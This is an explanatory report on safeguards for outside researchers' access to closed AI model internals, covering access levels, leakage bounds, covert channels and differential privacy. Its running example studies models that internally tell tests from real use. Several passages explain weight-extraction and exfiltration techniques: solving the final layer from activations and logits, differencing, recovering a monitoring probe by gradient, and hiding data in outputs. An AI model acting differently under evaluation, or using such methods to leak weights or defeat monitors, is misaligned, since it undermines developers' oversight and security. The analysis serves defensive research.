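# Technical safeguards on outside researchers' access to the internals of closed AI models

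## What outside researchers ask for and what the answers can give away

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps its weights secret. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer. Customers of a closed model can usually only send requests and get replies. Outside researchers are people and organisations that study the model without working for the developer, such as academics, government institutes, and testing organisations like METR and Apollo Research. They often want to read the numbers the model computes while producing a reply, and sometimes to change those numbers and see what happens.

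Developers are reluctant to give this access, with some reason. Someone with enough answers about a model's internals could rebuild part of the model. Several technical safeguards aim to allow the research while limiting what it reveals. A developer can return only summary statistics, add random noise to results, cap the number of queries, keep and audit logs, review a researcher's code before it runs, or run the model inside hardware that hides the contents of memory from the machine's operator. Each safeguard also makes some research harder or impossible.

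### One study and the numbers it needs

Developers test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, but these tests lose much of their value if a model behaves differently whenever the input looks like a test. Researchers therefore have reason to ask whether a model internally represents the difference between a test and ordinary use.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. After the last layer, the model computes logits, which are scores for every possible next token, and converts them into probabilities. To look for a distinction between tests and ordinary use, a researcher runs the model on test prompts and ordinary conversations, records the activations, and trains a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts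 a property of a text from its activations, in this case whether the text is a test prompt or an ordinary conversation.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Its test set had 200 examples, half from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and half from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. At the best layer, every model's probe had an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. More than 93.9% of samples scored zero for any mention of being under evaluation, so a researcher who had only the replies would have seen almost no sign of what the probes detected.

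Probe performance depends a good deal on the layer, and at several layers, particularly in the Olmo family, the probes did worse than chance. Nobody knows the best layer in advance, so the researcher asks for all of them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covered 35 models, found the best layer at a median of 46% of the way through the model's layers.

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To check that, researchers use steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding to or removing from its activations. In the 35-model study, adding the test-versus-use direction at a single layer moved the behavioural measure by at most 0.017 in the three models tried. Getting this useful negative result required permission to write activations as well as read them. Bucknall and Trager interviewed researchers for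 *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) and found that work on how a model's internals produce its behaviour often needs both kinds of permission.

Two other common tools are sparse dictionaries and gradients. Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples and so finds only what the researcher already thought to look for, a sparse dictionary needs no labels. It is a learned set of directions, usually from a sparse autoencoder, that represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. A person can then look at which texts activate a given direction. A gradient measures how much an output would change for a small change in an input, an activation or a weight. In the running example, gradients could show which words in a test prompt mark it as a test.

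All 35 models in that study have public weights, so nobody had to ask for access. On a closed model, the same study would need internal access, meaning permission to read or change activations, gradients or logits, with or without possession of the weights. Even the research interface that Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023 included logits and fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) among its core features but left out activations.

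### What the developer stands to lose

The weights are the obvious asset to protect. A developer can lose them by handing over a copy, but answers to researchers' requests can also reveal them piece by piece. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite earlier attack papers to warn that access to activations and gradients could let an evaluator recover internal parameters, embedding layers (the part that turns tokens into numbers) or even weights. The number of answers needed depends on the size of the model and the precision of each answer.

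The architecture, meaning the model's size and layout, leaks much more easily. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities computed from the logits, can be enough to work out a model's hidden dimension, which is the length of the activation list at each layer. Anyone who has an activation list can simply count its entries. A table with one probe score per layer reveals the number of layers.

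The third asset is private text, either in the training data or in prompts. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists two relevant tests among those that limited internal access permits: membership inference, which checks whether a given text was in the training set, and model inversion, which rebuilds training samples. In the evaluation-awareness study the researcher supplies the prompts, so the exposure looks small. It grows if the developer's hidden instructions precede each prompt, or if the team asks for real customer conversations as its sample of ordinary use. That request would be scientifically reasonable, because real traffic is the best comparison.

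Finally, a model's answers can help a rival copy its abilities. Training a new model on an existing model's answers, known as distillation, requires no access to internals. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute with support from Google, cites OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through heavy automated querying. Logits are more useful for distillation than finished replies because they show the whole range of words the model was likely to produce.

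Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate the risk of model theft as medium for plain querying and high for reading internals. But the row for reading internals covers both activations and the weights themselves, so a request for activations from 200 prompts gets the same rating as a request to download the model. Steering is likewise grouped with permanent changes such as fine-tuning and planted backdoors, in the row for writing to internals, which they rate the riskiest. Steering can weaken a model's refusals, which is a real danger, but it leaves the weights unchanged. Hurel and colleagues say the ratings are only indicative, and they are too coarse to help much in judging the risk of a probing study.

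### Who might be asking

A dishonest researcher has genuine credentials and uses a plausible project as cover. Background checks, contracts and the threat of a lawsuit offer some protection against such a person.

Signed agreements have no effect on someone who steals an account, because the thief signed nothing. The thief also looks the same as the real owner to the host's software. Hurel and colleagues describe an August 2025 case in which attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to extract large volumes of data. The relevant defences are short-lived credentials and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

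Sensitive material can become public through carelessness, without bad intent. Tlaie and Farrell describe an evaluator leaving credentials in an unsecured repository and somebody accidentally posting an access key in public. The most damaging example in Hurel and colleagues' report is Meta's LLaMA model, which the company gave to approved outside researchers in early 2023 and whose full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Carelessness can also be much subtler. Both evaluation-awareness papers of 2026 give layer positions as a fraction of total depth, which makes models comparable and also happens to hide the number of layers. But if a chart has one dot per layer, readers can still count the layers.

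Results can also be pooled. One party may control several accounts (Sybil accounts) to get around per-account limits, or a stranger may combine results from the papers of separate, honest teams that each received a modest set of answers. Rules applied to one account at a time will catch neither case. The seven risk categories in Hurel and colleagues' report don't include pooling; the closest point is that long-term access lets one party accumulate information.

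Most of this doesn't require a sophisticated attacker. Tlaie and Farrell place twelve threats to remote evaluation on a five-step scale of attacker capability. Seven are on the two lowest steps, which cover hobbyists and opportunistic professional hackers. Nation-state espionage and attacks that measure a chip's timing or power use are at the top.

### Access levels and the EU Code

Negotiations over access long lacked a common vocabulary. Charnock and colleagues propose one with three levels, each combining depth of access to the model, information about it, and time.

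Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators send queries and see outputs, including the model's written reasoning, and can use versions without safety training or with the safety filters off. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. It adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its next token, log-probabilities, and the safety filters' responses. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators get full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any objective they write, and a detailed account of the training data. They have at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3.

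The evaluation-awareness study doesn't fit neatly into these access levels. The paper's description of access depths counts viewing inner activations as grey-box, but its itemised lists include activations only at AL3, not at AL2. A team that wants to read a few layers and change nothing therefore has to ask for the top level or argue for an exception. Hurel and colleagues, restating the scheme, put partial activations in AL2 and the weights in AL3. The original AL3 list does not include a copy of the weights, and Charnock and colleagues point out that an interface can offer deep access while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. They consider AL2 feasible for leading developers now. They recommend AL3 for cases such as a large jump in capabilities, or when privacy-preserving tools can reliably support it, so access at the top level depends partly on how well the safeguards work.

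The levels are an interpretation of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. In the English text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories promise evaluation teams "adequate access", which includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and logits. Signatories must also weigh the security risks of deeper access to the model and put suitable protections in place. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

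Independent outside evaluators get the same entitlement if they have relevant expertise, security protocols and an agreement to protect confidential information. A developer can do without them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The entitlement is narrower after release. Evaluators get free access to the strongest version of the model, its written reasoning and its least restricted version, but the text does not mention activations.

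The phrase "as appropriate" leaves open how much access the Code requires. Charnock and colleagues take black-box access as the minimum, and they say this is their interpretation. A reader who starts from the Code's explicit mention of activations and gradients could fairly expect more.

### From request to published result

Suppose a university team wants to run the evaluation-awareness study on a closed model and the developer agrees to host it. The developer checks who the applicants are, signs a contract with them and issues accounts that expire on a set date.

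The team then writes a program that runs 200 prompts, trains a probe at every layer and reports the scores. A reviewer checks the code before it runs and can confirm that only scores leave the system. The reviewer will find it much harder to tell whether the prompts are what they seem, because carefully chosen inputs can make a harmless program return informative answers. The system also counts the job against a query budget, which limits the number of queries, or the amount of measured leakage, for each account or group.

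In remote execution, the researcher's program runs on the developer's or host's machines and only its results come back. The model may run in an enclave, hardware that encrypts memory in use and isolates it from the machine's operator. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software the enclave is running, so both sides can check that it is the program the reviewer approved. This matters most when the host is a third party that the developer does not fully trust.

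In a hypothetical model with 60 layers and 5,000 activations per token at each layer, reading one token from each of 200 prompts produces 60 million numbers. Under a summary-only rule, where only statistics over many inputs can be released, the team receives just 60 probe scores, one per layer. The rule works only if the inputs differ substantially, because an average over near-identical prompts is close to an individual activation.

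Egress control, the checks on everything that leaves, may also round the scores or add noise to them. With the right amount of noise, the host can offer differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the distribution of an output changes little when one record in the data changes. The guarantee covers individual records, so it does not hide that there are 60 scores, and therefore 60 layers.

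For the steering test, the team needs the direction the probe found, which is 5,000 numbers per layer. It is debatable whether this counts as a summary, because it is a statistic over many inputs but also a detailed object in the model's internal coordinates. The host can avoid the question by keeping the direction on its own systems, running the steering there, and returning only the change in behaviour. The team then cannot examine the direction on its own machines or compare it with directions from other models.

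The system also logs the job, and an auditor can later compare logs across accounts for signs of extraction, which means rebuilding some of a model's weights, design or abilities from its answers. But the EU Code, in the Future of Life Institute text, bars signatories from undermining external evaluations by storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This rule makes sense because a developer that reads the tests could prepare for them. A developer that relies on logs to catch extraction therefore has to get that permission first, presumably in the contract.

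Finally, the team publishes. No technical control is left, so only a person reading the draft will notice a chart with 60 dots. For evaluators working after release, the Code lets a developer delay publication by at most 30 business days in ordinary cases.

| Safeguard | Leak it addresses | Leak it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Remote execution | A copy of the weights leaving with the researcher | Whatever the returned results reveal |
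| Summary-only output | Individual activations, and the private text they may carry | Model size and layer count; many summaries that add up |
| Added noise and differential privacy | The trace of any single record; fine numerical detail | Facts common to all records, such as the number of layers; noise that repeated queries average away |
| Query budget | Bulk copying through one account | A single very revealing answer; pooled or Sybil accounts, if the cap is per account |
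| Logging and audit | Extraction that shows up as a pattern over time, including across accounts if someone compares them | Anything that left before the auditor looked; what a paper discloses |
| Approved-code review | Programs that export more than the study needs | Approved programs run on cleverly chosen inputs |
| Hardware enclave | Weights or prompts read by the machine's operator or an intruder | Everything the approved program is meant to return |
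| Vetting, contracts and expiring accounts | Dishonest applicants; forgotten accounts | A thief using a valid account; honest teams whose published results add up |

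## Theory on how much one query can reveal

A host can limit what an answer reveals by limiting its size. An answer of k numbers, each stored in b bits, has at most 2^(kb) possible values, so it reveals at most kb bits about anything the host wants to keep secret.

Suppose an attacker's best single guess at the secret has probability p of being right before any answer arrives. Different answers may prompt different guesses, but each of those guesses had probability at most p beforehand. There are 2^(kb) possible answers, so the chance of guessing right after reading one is at most 2^(kb) × p. Each bit of the answer therefore at most doubles the attacker's chance. This holds whatever strategy the attacker uses, and whether or not the program adds noise.

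*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) proved that the leak reaches its ceiling, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, in a common case where a program always returns the same output for the same secret and all values of the secret are equally likely. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a whole data centre. If only 10 GB leaves, no attack can have stolen more than 10 GB.

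### The ceiling in numbers

Suppose a model has one trillion weights stored at 8 bits each, for a total of 8×10^12 bits, or 1 TB. It has 60 layers and computes 10,000 activations per token at each layer, stored at 16 bits each. The activations for one token at one layer form an activation vector, which takes 160,000 bits, or 20 kB. Rinberg and colleagues count about 17 bits per token of text, because each token is one choice from a vocabulary of about 100,000.

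| Answer | Largest possible leak | Answers needed to reach 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One probe accuracy, to three decimals | about 10 bits | 800 billion |
| One text reply of 500 tokens | 8,500 bits (about 1 kB) | about 940 million |
| One activation vector | 160,000 bits (20 kB) | 50 million |
| Activations at all 60 layers, for one token from each of 200 prompts | 1.9 billion bits (240 MB) | about 4,200 |

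For a study that returns only probe scores, the ceiling rules out recovering the model's weights, because sixty scores carry about 600 bits, far too few to reconstruct a trillion weights. The ceiling does not rule this out for bulk activations. Training a sparse dictionary can take 500 million activation vectors, which come to 10 TB, ten times the size of the weights.

A thief may also need much less than 1 TB. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight. After further training to repair the damage, its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam for language models, fell by only 1.6%. At that rate a trillion weights fit in 144 GB, the size of about 7 million activation vectors. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models compress even better, perhaps to 0.1 bits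 per weight for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, but they infer this from the numerical error in the compressed weights and did not test how well the compressed model performs. Their method also needs the weights as input, so it matters most where a researcher's program runs on a machine that can read them. A developer who caps outgoing data should still set the cap far below the stored size of the model.

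### Answers that reach the ceiling

For linear calculations, real answers can reveal as much as the ceiling allows. A layer that computes y = Wx, where x is a list of n numbers and y is a list of m numbers, has a table W of n × m weights. A researcher can recover all of them from n inputs, none of which is a linear combination of the others, and their exact outputs. If the inputs are the columns of a square table X and the outputs are the columns of Y, then Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹. The n outputs contain n × m numbers, exactly as many as there are weights.

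Most language models have a layer like this as their last step, which multiplies the final activation vector by a table of weights to produce the logits. With 10,000 activations and a vocabulary of 100,000, that table has a billion weights, or 0.1% of the example model. A researcher who receives both the activations that enter this step and all the logits that leave it, for 10,000 sufficiently varied tokens, can solve for the whole table. A request for only the activations or only the logits looks routine. Withholding the activations is not a complete defence, since Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that recovered a model's final layer through its public interface.

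A single gradient query can reach the ceiling. A linear scorer multiplies each of its d input numbers by a weight and adds up the results, so its gradient with respect to the input is the list of weights, whatever the input. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) uses this as its opening example of how explanations of a model's decisions can reveal the model. Many probes are linear scorers. If a developer monitors traffic with a linear probe, and an interface lets a researcher take the gradient of the probe's raw score, one query reveals the entire probe.

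### Why deep networks give away less per number

Language models are not linear from end to end, and each number in their answers usually reveals much less than it would for a linear model. Milli and colleagues analysed the simplest non-linear case, a network with one hidden layer of h units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the d inputs and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The gradient at a given input is the sum of the weight lists of the active units, those whose weighted sum is positive, so an attacker gets one list of d numbers in which the weights of many units are mixed. A second input that activates the same units produces the same gradient and so gives the attacker no new information.

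The network, with d inputs and h units, has about d × h weights and each gradient has d numbers, so an attacker needs at least about h gradients. Milli and colleagues proved that on the order of h log h gradients are enough, provided no unit's weight list is a mixture of the others. Mixing therefore raises the number of gradients needed by only a logarithmic factor in this case. An attacker who sees only outputs, one number at a time, needs at least on the order of d × h queries. With 1,000 inputs and 500 units, the minimum is about 500 gradients, compared with about 500,000 outputs. Milli and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to a network with one more layer.

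With more layers, each answer depends on the weights of several layers at once, and the equations become harder to solve. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), which attacks classifiers that return only their chosen label, describes two further obstacles. Small errors in the weights recovered from early layers accumulate, and the pattern of active units in later layers varies little from input to input, so each new query adds less information. The test networks had only four or six hidden layers of 16 units and were far smaller than a language model. Attackers have met these difficulties so far, but nothing guarantees that they will persist. A developer therefore can't rely on depth as it can on the bit ceiling, which is a theorem.

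Internal access also removes some of the protection that depth provides when customers see only a network's inputs and outputs. A researcher who can read the values entering and leaving one layer faces a shallow problem again. If the interface exposes the values just before and after a single multiplication by a weight table, the Y = WX calculation applies directly. Which activations a host exposes therefore matters as well as how many. A host could, for example, return activations from one point in each layer and withhold the intermediate values within the layer, which would still allow most probing studies.

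### Why a cap for the weights does not protect the architecture

A layer count below 128 fits in 7 bits, and a width (the length of the activation vector) below 65,536 fits in 16. Rinberg and colleagues illustrate how much a few bits can reveal with the game of twenty questions, in which about 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one object among millions. A host that limited each researcher to 1 GB of output would keep 99.9% of the example model's 1 TB out of reach, but that 1 GB could hold the layer count and width hundreds of millions of times over.

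No practical cap on the volume of answers can prevent this leak, because any cap tight enough to block 7 bits would also block a single probe accuracy. The architecture stays hidden only if the answer would have been the same for every architecture the developer might have used. This suggests controlling the shape of answers instead. In the evaluation-awareness study, the host could report probe scores at twenty fixed relative depths (5% of the way through the model, 10%, and so on) for every model it hosts. Researchers could not then infer the number of layers from the number of scores. They would lose some resolution, but that looks tolerable for studies that already compare models by relative depth.

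This control covers only the count. The scores could still leak some information about the model's size, for instance if larger models tend to produce better probes.

### Two measures of a leak

The number of bits in an answer sets the maximum it can leak. Researchers measure how much it actually leaks using the probabilities of the secret's possible values, and the two most common measures can rank the same programs in opposite orders.

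Shannon entropy measures average uncertainty. For a secret S that takes the value s with probability p(s), it is H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂(1/p(s)), the minimum average number of bits needed to transmit the secret. The Shannon leakage of an answer Z, also called mutual information, is H(S) − H(S|Z), the uncertainty about the secret before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it.

Min-entropy considers only the attacker's best guess at a secret S. If V(S) is the probability of the most likely value, min-entropy is log₂(1/V(S)). Min-entropy leakage is log₂(V(S|Z)/V(S)), where V(S|Z) is the attacker's average chance of guessing right after seeing the answer Z. Each bit of leakage doubles the attacker's average chance of guessing right in one try.

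Smith shows why the difference matters with two small programs that handle a random 64-bit secret. The first prints the secret if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise. The second always prints the last nine bits. The first is more dangerous because it reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 55 bits unknown. By Shannon leakage, the second looks worse, with 9 bits against about 8.2 for the first. Min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for the first and 9 for the second, which matches the danger much better.

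For the weights, Shannon leakage is a reasonable guide, because nobody guesses a trillion weights in one try and a thief gains roughly in proportion to the amount collected. But an average over thousands of jobs can hide one job that copied out a layer, so it makes sense to also check the worst query.

Min-entropy is the right measure of leakage for private text. Suppose an approved program returns a customer's 1,000-bit message word for word in one job out of a thousand and nothing useful otherwise. The Shannon leakage is only about 1 bit per job, but the min-entropy leakage is about 990 bits, because the attacker's chance of knowing the message rises from practically zero to one in a thousand. Min-entropy also suits the model's architecture, which has few plausible values and is fully revealed by a single correct guess.

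Min-entropy can also mislead, because two programs that leak the same amount in one query can leak very different amounts over many. For a 64-bit password, a program that checks whether a guess is correct leaks 1 bit, because it doubles an attacker's chance of finding the password from one in 2^64 to one in 2^63. A program that reports whether the password is larger than a guess also leaks 1 bit. Repeating the size comparison 64 times finds the password, but 64 guesses with the checker almost certainly won't.

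A third measure, maximal leakage, suits a host that can't predict what a dishonest researcher is after, because it doesn't assume a particular target. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) describes it as the logarithm of the factor by which an answer improves the chance of guessing any function of the secret. According to *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018), its value stays the same if the attacker chooses the target after seeing the answer, makes several guesses, or needs only to come close. To compute it exactly, though, the host would need the probability of every answer for every possible secret, which nobody can tabulate for a trillion weights. In practice the host uses the bit ceiling instead, which also limits maximal leakage because the doubling argument holds for any function of the secret.

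### Estimates for language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimated Shannon leakage for seven language models under three attacks: extracting the hidden instructions that precede a user's prompt, getting harmful replies past the model's safety training, and recovering text the model was meant to have unlearned. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the reply, about a hundred when they could see logits, and a few dozen when they could see the model's full written reasoning. Logits or reasoning added roughly half a bit of leakage per query. For attacks that adapted each query to earlier answers, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request did not use the logits.

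A host cannot apply Kaneko and Baldwin's figure of half a bit per query to activations, because they measured leakage about whether an attack succeeds, and their targets were behaviour and hidden text, not weights. They also treat queries as independent draws. Their estimation method gives a lower bound, so the true leakage may be higher, and a safety limit based on their figure could allow too much.

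Kaneko and Baldwin's main formula also fails in some cases. Under it, an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries to bring the error rate down to ε when each query leaks I bits. But if one query returns a clear yes or no to the only question the attacker cares about, I is 1 bit and the attacker is certain after one query, while the formula gives a minimum of about ten for an error rate of 0.1%. They also derive a version for a secret with K possible values, which requires at least ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1)/I queries, and this one holds in the yes-or-no case if the values are equally likely. For a layer count with 128 equally likely values, a leak of half a bit per query and an error rate of 1%, it gives a minimum of 12 queries. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) uses a simpler rule, dividing the bits in the secret by the bits leaked per query, and notes that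 one pointed question may be enough if nothing stops the model from answering it.

Bits are a poor measure of how much answers help a rival copy a model's abilities. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, a small model, Claude Haiku, asked a stronger one, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right, these ten bits of help let Haiku solve 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of the gain came from the extra thinking. When Haiku answered its own questions, it solved 19% of such problems in a set of school mathematics problems, against 23% with help from Opus, and it did better without Opus on a set of competition problems. Haiku also needs new answers for every problem, so the result doesn't mean that ten bits transfer an ability. But a cap on bits that makes stealing the weights hopeless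 can still leave plenty of room for useful help, to thieves as well as honest users.

### The confinement problem

All of these calculations assume that the host has counted everything the researcher can observe. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, explained why this is difficult. He considered a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote, and asked how to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. In research access, the researcher's code corresponds to the program and the developer to the customer. The customer has some evidence when the program gives wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

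Lampson listed ways for data to escape and sorted them into three groups. Storage channels are anything the program can write and an outsider can read, such as files, file locks and memory that survives between calls. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, and his example was the bill for the service. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. One example is the load a program puts on the machine, which another program can notice as a change in speed. Adding noise to a covert channel doesn't close it, because as long as the program has any effect on the system, a suitable code can get a message through, though perhaps very slowly.

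When a researcher's program runs next to a closed model, the easiest place to hide data is the approved output. If the program reports a probe accuracy as a 64-bit number, three decimals need only about 10 bits, and the other 54 can carry hidden data. The host prevents this by rounding the number in its own software after the program finishes. Running time and errors need their own limits. If a job may run for up to an hour and the researcher can see when it ended to the nearest second, the running time can take 3,600 values and carry almost 12 bits. A crash carries 1 bit, and a 200-character free-text error message carries up to 1,600, more than twice as much as 60 probe scores rounded to three decimals.

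Whether these amounts matter depends on the size of the secret. At 12 bits per job, leaking 1 TB through running times would take about 670 billion jobs. A 16-digit card number in a customer's conversation has only about 53 bits, so five jobs would be enough to leak it.

Text replies are also a large, legitimate channel through which data can leak. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server running the model and hides weights in the word choices of ordinary replies. The proposed defence recomputes each reply on a separate trusted machine with the same random seed and checks that the model could plausibly have produced every token. Each token can then hide at most the logarithm of the number of tokens the checker would accept. On an open model with 30 billion weights, this left less than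 0.5% of the traffic usable for smuggling, which would slow a thief down more than 200 times. The check catches tampering with the model's computation, but it would not catch an approved research program that encodes data on purpose, because the trusted machine would run the same program and get the same output.

Lampson proposed that the customer fix in advance everything the program feeds into legitimate and covert channels, and that the operating system enforce those values even if it has to slow the program down. For a research host, this could mean giving every job the same time slot, returning all results at the end of it, and replacing detailed error messages with a single generic one. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but that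 closing covert channels seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much the covert channels can carry. For example, a host might report running times to the nearest ten minutes, which leaves six possible values in an hour and under 3 bits per job.

These restrictions also burden honest researchers, mainly when their code fails. With only a generic error message, they can't see which line broke, and with fixed time slots, they can take an hour to discover a trivial mistake. Hosts could reduce the burden by letting teams debug with full error messages on an open-weight model behind the same interface, and applying the strict rules only to runs on the closed model.

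## Theory on how answers add up across queries and accounts

Suppose a host exports only averages over at least 100 prompts, a minimum-size rule of the kind common in health research. A researcher asks for the average activation vector over 101 prompts, then for the average over the first 100 of them. Both requests obey the rule, but 101 times the first average minus 100 times the second is exactly the activation vector of the last prompt. This technique, called differencing, works just as well if the requests come from two accounts, neither of which has made a suspicious query.

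Rounding gives some protection, because the subtraction multiplies the rounding error by roughly the combined size of the two sets. If the host rounds to three decimals, the recovered numbers can be off by 0.1 with sets of about 100 prompts and by 1 with sets of about 1,000. But a researcher can recover the same vector from many different pairs of averages and average the results, which removes much of the error. Returning only averages also doesn't reduce the total information that leaves the host, because n exact averages over n suitably varied subsets of n prompts determine all n activation vectors. The linear algebra is the same as for recovering a weight table from its inputs and outputs.

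### Rebuilding data from inexact answers

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that inexact answers have the same problem. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result. In its setup, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, and the attacker knows everything else about them. The attacker asks how many people in a given group have the bit set to 1, and the host answers each question with an error of at most αn, where α is a fraction such as 5%.

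Suppose an attacker can ask how many ones there are in every possible group drawn from n people, and each of the host's answers is within αn of the true count. Any list of bits that fits all the answers to within the same error is then right for all but at most 4αn people. If the errors are at most 5% of n, the list gets at least 80% of the secrets right. To see why, suppose a list fits every answer but is wrong about more than 4αn people. Each mistake is either a one that should be a zero or a zero that should be a one, so one of these kinds of mistake affects more than 2αn people. The attacker asked about exactly that group, and the list's count for it differs from the true count by more than 2αn. But both counts are within αn of the host's answer, so they can't differ by more than 2αn.

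That attack needs 2^n questions, which is impractical for any sizeable n. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only on the order of n random questions, but the errors must be well below √n. With 10,000 people and counts accurate to within 10, the attacker would get on the order of 100 bits wrong. The attack still works if a quarter of the answers are badly wrong, and it extends to secret real numbers, such as the coordinates of an activation vector.

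Cohen and colleagues note that histograms and counts above a threshold reveal much less than counts over arbitrary groups, so a host can answer them privately with smaller errors. They also warn that preventing reconstruction does not guarantee privacy. If a host answered every question from a random half of its data, nobody could rebuild 75% of the secrets, but the answers could still reveal everything about the people in that half.

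### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy deals with this by limiting how much the answers can depend on any single record. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the program's noise. A smaller ε means the output depends less on any one record, and δ is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails.

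Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, give a formula that translates ε into a limit on an attacker's success. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether a record was in the data ends up with a chance of at most 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). With a negligible δ, the limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 62% at ε = 0.5 and 73% at ε = 1. At ε = 10 it is 99.995%, which is practically no protection. Processing a private answer further can't weaken the guarantee, so a researcher can plot, share or publish it with no additional privacy loss.

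To know how much noise to add, the host needs the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that replacing one record can change the answer. Raw activation vectors have no fixed maximum length, so the host first clips them, shrinking any vector longer than a chosen limit down to that limit. If the limit is 1, replacing one of n vectors moves their mean by at most 2/n. The Gaussian mechanism then adds normally distributed noise to each coordinate, with standard deviation

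σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

a formula that holds for ε below 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is about 10.6 × Δ, or 21.2/n.

| Vectors in the mean | Noise per coordinate | Length of the noise over 10,000 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0021 | 0.21 |

The true mean has a length of at most 1, so with 1,000 vectors the noise is much larger than the mean. If the true mean has length 0.5, the cosine similarity between the noisy mean and the true one is about 0.92 with 10,000 vectors and about 0.23 with 1,000, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With the 200 prompts used in the evaluation-awareness study, the released vector would be almost entirely noise.

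Most of the noise comes from asking for 10,000 numbers at once. If a researcher already has a direction and wants only the average activation along it, the total noise with 1,000 vectors is 0.021. But to release means at all 60 layers with the same overall guarantee, the host has to multiply the noise by √60, about 7.7, and would need about 77,000 vectors to bring the noise length at each layer back to 0.21.

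Good design can recover some of the accuracy lost to noise. For a steering direction, a researcher needs the difference between two means, which may be much shorter than either mean. *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that takes the difference between the activations for two contrasting completions within each private example, scales these differences, averages them, and adds Gaussian noise. Whatever the two completions have in common cancels out before the scaling, so it doesn't count toward the length limit. The method also edits only some layers, which reduces the noise needed. Experiments on language models have measured how much noise degrades results in practice, but the arithmetic alone suggests that small studies will suffer most.

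### How the losses accumulate

Under basic composition, the ε values of separate answers add up, and so do the δ values. So a hundred answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10.

Advanced composition gives a smaller total by accepting a slightly larger δ. Random noise sometimes makes an answer more revealing than expected and sometimes less, and over many answers these deviations partly cancel. For k answers at ε each and an extra allowance δ′, the total is

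ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, this comes to about 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3. With the same ε and δ′, basic composition gives a smaller total than advanced composition for fewer than about 35 answers.

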